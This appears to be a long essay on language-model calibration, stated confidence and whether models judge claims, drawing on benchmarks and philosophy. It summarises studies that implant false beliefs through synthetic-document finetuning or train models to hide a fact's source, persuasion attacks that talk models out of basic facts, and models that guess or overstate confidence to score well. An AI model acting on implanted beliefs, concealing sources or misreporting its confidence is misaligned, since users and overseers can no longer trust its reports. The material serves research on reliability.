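Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities, so users have to ask for confidence as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each four-option question with a letter and a confidence number from 0 to 100. They warn that the number may partly reflect how the prompt is framed. Computed confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang could greatly change an answer's token score by changing the text before it.

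Repeated sampling gauges a model's confidence by how often its answers agree, without using token probabilities or a stated percentage. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Disagreement can also mislead when a question has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would seldom repeat itself, yet about three-quarters of its answers would be right.

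### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the practice of asking a model for the probability that its own answer is true, and called this probability P(True). They used Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only on next-token prediction.

When the prompt listed a multiple-choice question's options with letters, the largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those options were correct, even on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

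The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers that people had written. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than discrimination. The models also did better when given five of their own attempts at a question before judging one of them, although this helped less with long answers such as computer programs. With these aids, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

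Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They also tested the predictor on other kinds of task and compared it with one trained on those tasks as well.

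| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on all four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

In the arithmetic row, the predictor trained on trivia ranked problems better than it did trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse because its probabilities no longer matched the observed frequencies. On story completion, it gave uniformly low probabilities and scored much worse than a constant prediction of 50% would have. A good record in one area is therefore some reason to expect useful ranking in another, but a poor reason to take the percentages literally.

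### What preference training does

Kalai and colleagues reproduce two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Afterwards they no longer did. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in models trained with RLHF. They explain that such training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, so a modest preference for one answer becomes near-certainty. Temperature scaling with a single constant, 2.5, largely restored their models' calibration on three sets of questions, though they add that heavier training might do harm that this method cannot undo.

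Users were not necessarily better off with the model before this training, because calibrated probabilities inside the network help the user only if the output conveys them. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the program still picks a date and prints it, and the user sees a plain statement that is almost certainly false. Kalai and colleagues prove, with a theorem that relates generating statements to classifying them, that a base model calibrated over texts must produce some errors of this kind.

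### Recent models

The percentages that recent models state vary greatly in quality. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished questions, three times each. Someone who guessed among the four options and always gave 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models scored worse than that baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, though it was among the newer models. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

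A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the two best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143. Varying its confidence between questions lowered that by a little over a quarter. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, so a constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, and varying the confidence cut that in half. Gemini did well mostly by knowing more, while the volunteer did well mostly by noticing which answers were doubtful. This is one person and one set of questions, but it shows why a good Brier score should not be read as good calibration.

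Some of the questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models usually gave 25% confidence on these, but the better ones guessed right more often than that, so they were underconfident on obviously unanswerable questions. Questions that only look answerable seem to be more dangerous. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe, with the option of answering "NA" for unknown ones. About a third of the responses gave a classification instead. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A low rate does not by itself show good judgement, since a model that answered "NA" for every name would score 0%.

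Overconfidence also persists in more capable systems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on models that answered questions as agents, sometimes with the relevant evidence buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Its low confidence was a useful but rare signal. In the condition with buried evidence, it gave less than 90% to only five of its 123 answers, and only one of those five was right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its percentages more widely and was close to calibrated when the evidence wasn't buried and mildly overconfident when it was.

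An experiment with unsolved mathematics found the largest gap. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). After they removed conjectures that others had already settled or that were badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 61.7%, which predicts about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, while giving every conjecture 10% would have scored about 0.093.

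Even so, the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking would have helped a mathematician with limited time choose where to start, though the percentages themselves were unreliable. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because only nine conjectures were solved and several of the solutions relied on the same idea.

The design also made overconfidence likely, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% tends to keep those it has overrated. Its estimates for the other problems are unknown. These probabilities also concern whether the model would succeed at a task, not whether a given claim is true. Still, selection alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 54 and nine.

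### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage this behaviour. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy, however small *p* is. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so a model that guesses when unsure will tend to be chosen over an otherwise identical one that abstains.

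*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% of its answers right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When both models were instructed to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

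These figures also show how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. About 43% of the answers it chose to give in the first test were right. Assuming those answers stayed the same in the second test, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. The model's abstentions were therefore informative, but an accuracy score counted them as failures.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 75% the cost is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The expected score from answering is then

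*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

Suppose the 1,000 claims in the earlier example are answers that a system may either submit or withhold. System B submits the 600 to which it gives 95%, and scores 570 − 90 = 480. System A gives every answer 70%, which is below the threshold, so it withholds them all and scores 0. System C's confidence is always above the threshold, so it submits all 1,000 and scores 700 − 900 = −200. The rule therefore rewards discrimination and calibration together, whereas plain accuracy would rank C above B.

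Kalai and colleagues tried such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a stated penalty of 3, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. This means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right. It helped to have the model generate two answers, check whether they agreed, and abstain if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

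That is good evidence that the choice of test can reverse a decision about which method to adopt. It is weaker evidence that tests explain why models guess, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical models under the two kinds of scoring and compared them. Some developers have already moved in the proposed direction. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied its release, uses a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. But users rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them, so a model that abstains well when given an explicit penalty may not do so in ordinary use.

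Kalai and colleagues also warn against using calibration error to measure false answers. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and the largest possible when they are all right.

### Calibration as reliability

Goldman's theory depends on how many of the beliefs that a process produces are true. It does not work for degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, because a credence of 70% in a claim is neither true nor false.

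*Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (Dunn 2014) rejects one natural repair, which is to call a process reliable if its credences are close to the truth, meaning high for true claims and low for false ones. It argues that a highly reliable process for all-or-nothing beliefs leads to having many true beliefs, but a highly reliable process for credences can produce credences that are not close to the truth. Closeness also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who gives heads 50% on every toss of a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and nobody who lacks special information could do better. Someone who gives 90% to easy claims that are true 99% of the time scores about 0.018, even though her credences should be 99%.

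Dunn proposes instead that reliability for credences is calibration, an idea he traces to Ramsey. On this account the coin-tosser is perfectly reliable, but so is System A, which would give 70% to "7 × 8 = 54" as readily as to "7 × 8 = 56". If calibration were enough for justification, both of these verdicts would be fully justified, which is hard to accept. Dunn can avoid this result because he does not claim that reliability suffices for justification. His account also inherits the generality problem, since a system can be calibrated over a mixture of topics but overconfident about one of them, such as drug doses.

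*What is justified credence?* (2017) raises a related objection to Dunn's approach. It compares that approach with one by the philosopher Weng Hong Tang, who looks at the grounds for a credence rather than the process that formed it. It argues that the two accounts, properly understood, count the same credences as justified, and that both face what it calls the Connection Problem. If justification is what they take it to be, it is unclear how it connects with anything that makes a credence worth having, such as accuracy. Systems A and B illustrate this problem, because they are equally calibrated but B's credences are much more accurate.

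Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, links the two more closely by suggesting that the credences resulting from a statistical analysis are justified, compared with the alternatives, if they are on average closest to the objective probabilities. This standard works well for coins, but it is less clear how to apply it to a claim about who directed a film, where the facts are settled and the objective probability is presumably 0 or 1. Closeness to objective probability would then be closeness to the truth, which is the standard Dunn rejected.

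### Whether a number adds to a bare "true"

A listener can apply her own threshold to a percentage, accepting 90% for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose, whereas a bare "true" has somebody else's threshold built in. If the percentage is calibrated, she also doesn't need to know how often the system accepts false claims or what fraction of the claims it evaluates are true, because the number already reflects both.

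But most of this value comes from the system's record, not from the form of the verdict. Suppose System B output only "true" for its 600 claims and "false" for the other 400. A user who knew its record could read "true" as 95% and lose nothing. Without a record, the user can't tell whether "95%" is accurate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% shows how far off such a figure can be. A bare "true" can therefore have the same standing as a percentage. A percentage can hold more information, but someone has to check that it does.

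The check also has to use claims like the ones being evaluated, because a change in the base rate can spoil calibration. If only 200 of 1,000 claims were true, and B still gave 95% to the same shares of true and false claims, only 67% of the claims at "95%" would be true. A bare "true" from the same system would be wrong just as often, but a user who hears "true" may still ask how hard the questions were, while one who hears "95%" may assume the figure already accounts for that.

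## The difference between judging a claim true and producing the words

An actor playing a detective says, "The butler did it." The sentence means the same as it would in a real murder inquiry, but the actor has not accused anyone. Gottlob Frege explained such cases by distinguishing between grasping a thought, judging it true and asserting it. To grasp a thought is to understand what would have to be the case for it to be true. To judge it true is to accept it as true, and to assert it is to make that judgement known, usually with a declarative sentence. The actor grasps the thought, but on stage he neither judges it true nor asserts it.

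Someone who asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" expresses the thought that he did without judging it true. Frege also saw that no extra word turns a thought into a judgement. If an actor says "It is true that the butler did it" on stage, that is still only a line in the play. So if a language model can produce "Fincher directed Fight Club" without judging anything, it can produce "True" in the same way.

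### What judging might add

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Ernest Sosa distinguishes judging from guessing by what the speaker is trying to do. A quiz contestant with no idea who directed a film may say "Fincher" because there is no penalty for a wrong answer. She is trying to be right, and she may succeed, but she is guessing. On Sosa's account, someone who judges tries to be right reliably enough, through competence rather than luck, and will withhold an answer if her grounds are too weak.

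A model is in the contestant's position when it takes a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". GPT-5-mini, which mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, looks a little more like Sosa's judge. But a pattern of abstaining is an attempt to be reliable only if the model has aims.

Robert Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* (2000) compares a person with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, but it isn't judging, because it doesn't understand that red things are coloured or that being red all over rules out being green. For Brandom, judging means taking on a commitment that has consequences and that others may ask one to defend.

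Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can list what follows from the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club and what would count against it, but its only connection with the film is through text. Listing consequences is also easier than being bound by them. A model might output that red things aren't green and then, ten lines later, call an apple both red and green. To meet Brandom's condition, its verdicts would have to constrain its later answers.

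In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that judgement requires commitment to the world that the representations are about. Computers, he says, reckon. They calculate, often brilliantly, with representations that matter only to the people who use them. Suppose a prescription gives ten times the usual dose. A pharmacist who cares about the patient will stop, while a program that checks only whether the form is complete will let it through.

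Someone could easily add a dose check to the program. A defender of this view would say that the program then catches only the errors somebody foresaw, while a committed judge notices unforeseen ones. That is a good reason to doubt a system's reliability on unfamiliar cases, but a user can settle the doubt by testing the system on such cases, without first finding out whether it cares.

### Indifference to the truth

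Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" distinguishes the liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever serves his purpose without caring whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", and that this applies to all their output, including what happens to be true.

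Frankfurt's bullshitter does deceive people about one thing, his purposes. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong sense of "bullshit", which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's purposes, from a weak sense, which does not. They claim that models clearly meet at least one of these definitions. Since they also say they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions, the weak sense is easier to defend. But the weak sense requires only indifference to the truth, which is so common that even a thermometer has it.

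Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, draws a practical conclusion from the charge. Suppose a friend always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept for three hours, you can infer that he slept longer, because his lie depends on the facts. If a second friend has no idea how long he slept and picks a low number, you can't infer anything from it. Landes thinks that chatbots are like the second friend. He advises people to use chatbots only within their "epistemic reach", meaning for things they could check themselves, such as whether a piece of code works.

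This is sensible advice for anyone who has no record of a chatbot's accuracy, but the argument involves a confusion between not caring about the facts and not depending on them. The friend's number is worthless because nothing connects it with how long he slept. A chatbot's answers can depend on the facts through its training text, whether or not it cares about them. The claims of Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant were much better evidence before preference training than after it, though the assistant presumably cared no more about the truth then.

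Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model may likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This shows only that a model could track the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does.

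### Reliable but not reflective

Sosa also distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a reliable way of forming true beliefs, from reflective knowledge, which requires a justification for relying on it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models have something like animal knowledge. They generalise well from data, but they cannot evaluate evidence and have no access to the reasons their information is well founded. Hila concludes that they reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but create no new justification.

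Hila accepts that people also depend on reasons they have never examined. Only someone who understands the proof that transfinite numbers exist can fully justify believing in them, and everyone else has to trust mathematicians. This works as long as the mathematicians understand the proof. Hila worries that if experts start to accept correct answers from models without working through the reasons, society's beliefs will become less justified overall, even if they remain just as accurate.

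The claim that models only pass on existing justification now looks too strong, though that worry seems reasonable. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, a model solved nine open conjectures. Nobody had proved them, so the model had no existing justification to pass on. Hila could reply that a new result counts as knowledge only once people have understood and checked it, but mathematicians check one another's proofs too. A valid proof gives anyone who follows it a reason to accept the theorem, whoever or whatever wrote it. The model may still have no understanding of why the proof works. It would then lack reflective knowledge, but the proof would be no weaker.

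### Whether a model can assert or mean anything

A person who asserts something gives her word that it is true. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models cannot do this. People normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out and to speak accordingly. In a joint project, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return, because taking the benefit and giving nothing back would be mooching. If models had discursive respect, users would therefore owe it to them. Almotahari holds that users owe models no such respect, and infers that models lack it and so cannot assert.

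Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller defend the opposite view with the example of an airport loudspeaker. They ask why, if an employee's announcement is an assertion, the same announcement isn't one when a computer makes it. The message has the same function, and passengers gain knowledge from it in the same way. Someone who doubts that computers have beliefs or intentions could call the computer's announcement a quasi-assertion. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, quasi-assertion is not how people normally pass on knowledge.

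Almotahari's argument is weakest where it infers what a model is disposed to do from what users owe it. We can observe whether an output takes account of the user's question, and many chatbots' outputs do. Almotahari could say that this is not respect because the model doesn't deliberate, but then the argument needs an account of deliberation that excludes models. Without one, someone who is unsure what we owe models has little reason to accept the conclusion.

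Even if the argument succeeds, users could still learn from models. Almotahari suggests that models may transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do. But users would lose someone to hold to account. If a model cannot vouch for a claim, nobody has vouched for its verdict about a drug dose unless the company that deployed it has.

A more radical objection is that the model's words have no meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that, but what she said still seems false. Her intention therefore helped determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have infinitely many meanings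 and a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. They argue that language models lack such intentions.

One reply is that speakers can borrow meanings from their community. People who have had no contact with Aristotle can refer to him by deferring to others' use of his name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deference rarely settles which sense of an ambiguous word a speaker is using. Sita might defer to others on the sense of "bat" if she repeated an overheard remark without understanding it, but people seldom speak like that.

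Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about ambiguity is weaker against verdicts than against other outputs. When a user writes "A bat is stuck in the window. True or false?", the user already means a particular kind of bat, and "True" applies to that claim. This doesn't answer their general argument, because "True" is a string of letters too. But they grant that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs.

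### Turning the distinction into tests

We still need a way to recognise a judgement in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation must meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like. We can also use these conditions to form questions about verdicts.

| Condition | What the representation has to do | Question about a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right on matters the model should know | Does the model call well-known truths true? |
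| Coherence | Stay consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | If "A is left of B" gets "true", does "B is right of A"? |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way across subjects | Does the verdict play the same role for films as for medicine? |
| Use | Help to determine the model's outputs | Does the model act on the verdict in later tasks? |

Accuracy is one of the conditions because a model's true beliefs should help explain its success. The condition covers only questions the model ought to be able to answer, so a system can meet it and still have many false beliefs. Accuracy and coherence are not enough by themselves. A representation of what most Westerners believe would be fairly coherent and correct on most settled questions, but it would be wrong wherever popular opinion is wrong.

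It is also unclear how coherent a model's answers must be before it counts as believing a claim. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises a strict standard, under which a model believes a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that conflicts with it. No human meets this standard, since nobody has worked out all the consequences of arithmetic. A looser standard, which the paper derives from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but names Hamburg when the sentence is reworded would fail even the looser standard.

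A judge should also respond to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with good, irrelevant or misleading evidence. Good evidence raised both models' stated confidence, as it should. On school mathematics problems, however, misleading working raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly in the same test, from 92% to 88%, but the model was right only 17% of the time. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

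Anyone or anything that judges claims true should also be able to resist pressure that contains no evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five basic facts. In one approach, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then told it that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Some models accepted this. Others gave up 2 + 2 = 4 after the researchers used the models' earlier concessions about uncertainty to argue against it. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer, but some lines of attack still worked.

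The researchers searched for conversations that would make a model give in, which they defined as either endorsing the falsehood or suspending judgement. The study therefore shows that such conversations exist, but not how often an ordinary user would have one. Friendship is no evidence about where Spain's government sits, so the result is still a problem for anyone who thinks a model's verdict expresses a settled judgement.

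The remaining test is whether verdicts guide action. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), models considered 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social-science experiments with unknown results. For each case, the models answered 16 separate prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief *z* for each case, and then used *z* to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula was

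log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of *z*),

where *a* and *b* are fitted to the model's behaviour on other cases. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of *z* equal −*a*/*b*, so this point marks its threshold for acting.

The right probability threshold for ordering a medical test depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case of kidney disease is four times as bad as ordering a needless test, the expected harms are equal at a probability of 20%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. A model that puts the probability at 30% should then order the test, and it should also accept a bet with equivalent odds. The strongest models came close to this pattern, while weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording of the problem. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.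 In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

This is good evidence that a capable model's "30% likely" is connected with what it does next. Interpretationists ascribe beliefs to anything that behaves predictably as if it had them, so on their view this is evidence of belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion from simple choices, finding only a "weak, decision-local form of superficial belief". Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

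It is also unclear whose belief it would be. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before stating a probability. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model had produced. A user who sees one verdict therefore sees the result of one conversation, and another conversation with the same model might have produced a different verdict.

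### How deeply models hold implanted facts

It is hard to tell a deeply held belief from a well-rehearsed answer when the claim is true and appears throughout the training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting false facts in a model, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then tested whether the model used the false fact in other tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the fact resembled its activations for true statements.

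One study compared three ways of implanting a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B: writing a persuasive prompt, editing the weights directly, and synthetic document finetuning. The last method trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Direct editing worked badly throughout. Prompted models often used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but tended to abandon it under pressure.

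Models trained on the documents mostly kept affirming the claim in them. They did so even when Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

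These results may be compatible with Sokol and colleagues' finding that models can give up even 2 + 2 = 4, since a model could withstand one kind of pressure and give way to another. Slocum and colleagues used a fixed set of challenges, mostly arguments about the facts, while Sokol and colleagues changed tactics until something worked and often appealed to friendship or general scepticism.

The cake example also shows that a system can pass many tests of judgement and still be wrong. The trained model would call 450°F correct, defend it in an argument and set the oven accordingly. If depth of commitment makes an output a judgement, this output qualifies, even though baking at 450°F would burn the cake. Conversely, a calculator gives correct sums without any commitment to them.

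More recent work shows that depth is difficult to measure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained a single model to treat any fact placed in a special section of its prompt as its own knowledge. Its belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When users pushed back, these models gave up the facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

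The original model scored so low partly because, when it went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. Naming the source counts as a failure to believe, much as a person who says "according to the briefing" has not yet given her own judgement. But it is more useful to a user deciding whether to rely on the answer, because it tells her which source to check. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for naming the prompt. This raised the belief rate on some tests, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

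## Whether models check claims better than they generate them

Asking a model "Is that true?" about its own answer is useful only if the model can sometimes spot a mistake it has just made. Developers rely on the same ability when they have a model write many answers, grade them and keep the best one. In both cases, people hope that checking a claim is easier than producing it.

### Why checking can be easier

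Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trial division can take 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the 23rd prime, while checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets ordinary computers recover such primes from their product in a reasonable time.

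Remembered facts offer no such shortcut. A model with no information about Adam Kalai's birthday can't name the date, and it can't tell whether a suggested date such as 7 March is right, because nothing about the date itself shows this. Checking may still be easier when the model has a weak memory of the fact, just as many people who can't recall an actor's name will recognise it in a list.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore treat the computational and factual cases separately. They suggest an additional reason why recognition could be easier than generation for language models. A verdict is a choice between a few tokens, such as "True" and "False", while an answer requires a whole sequence of tokens to be right.

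### A theorem about generating and classifying

Kalai and colleagues show that calibrated base models must make errors. Their theorem relies on a link between generating claims and checking them. To produce only valid replies, a model must in effect separate valid candidates from wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that each prompt has a finite set of plausible replies, some valid and some wrong, and that the training distribution, the text from which training examples are drawn, contains only valid ones. Let *K* be the smallest number of wrong replies for any prompt, and *k* the largest number of valid ones. The generator's error rate, err, is the probability that the model gives a wrong reply to a random prompt.

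1. Set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items pair a prompt with a valid reply from the training distribution. The other half pair a prompt with one of its wrong replies, chosen uniformly at random.
2. Turn the model into a classifier for this test. The classifier accepts a reply if the model gives it a probability above 1/*K*, and otherwise rejects it. Its misclassification rate is err_IIV.
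3. Compare the two error rates. For any base model,

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − *k*/*K* − δ.

The term *k*/*K* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the replies the classifier accepts. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling its probabilities for those replies up or down.

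The factor of two comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. It accepts a wrong reply only if the model gives that reply a probability above 1/*K*, but the test selects the reply with a probability of at most 1/(2*K*). Such replies therefore add at least twice as much to the generator's error rate as to the classifier's. When the classifier rejects valid replies, a calibrated model still gives the rejected replies as much total probability as the training distribution does. Valid replies can receive little of that probability, since there are at most *k* of them per prompt and each gets at most 1/*K*. The rest must go to wrong replies. Valid replies make up only half the test, so the factor is again two.

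Suppose the prompts ask for the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up. Each prompt has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *k*/*K* is 2/364, or about 0.005. The training distribution always gives the right date, but 400 of the people didn't appear in the training sample. The model has learned the other 600 birthdays perfectly. The table compares three ways it could handle the 400 missing birthdays.

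| Reply for the 400 unknown birthdays | Generator's error rate | Classifier's error rate | δ | Theorem's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates equally likely | 39.9% | 20% | 0 | 39.5% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 20% | 0.4 | Below zero |
| One wrong date, with certainty | 40% | 20.1% | 0.4 | Below zero |

In the first row, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects all the dates for these people, including the right ones, and misclassifies 40% of the valid half of the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.2 − 0.005, very close to the actual error rate. The second row shows that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but its probabilities then no longer match the training distribution.

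Kalai and colleagues also relate the error rate on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, to how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the theorem consists of the model's probabilities and a cut-off, not a verdict from the model. A user who asks "Is it 7 March, true or false?" sees neither the probabilities nor the cut-off. That question is a new prompt, and the theorem doesn't limit how badly the model may answer it. Villuri and colleagues' small model, for example, gave useless verdicts even though its scores were informative.

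Even someone who could read the probabilities might learn nothing about the model's own answers. In the first row of the table, the classifier accepts the 600 answers the model knows and rejects its guesses about the other 400, so it catches every error. In the third row, it accepts all 1,000 answers, including the 400 wrong ones. Its misclassification rate is about 20% in both cases because the test uses random wrong dates, which rarely include the model's own wrong answers.

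It would also be a mistake to read the factor of two as showing that classifying is twice as easy. A classifier that guesses is wrong half the time, but a generator that guesses birthdays is wrong almost every time. For questions with exactly one right option out of *C*, Kalai and colleagues prove that at some cut-off

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × err_IIV.

With 365 options the factor is almost two, but with two options it is one, so the generator's minimum error rate is no higher than the classifier's.

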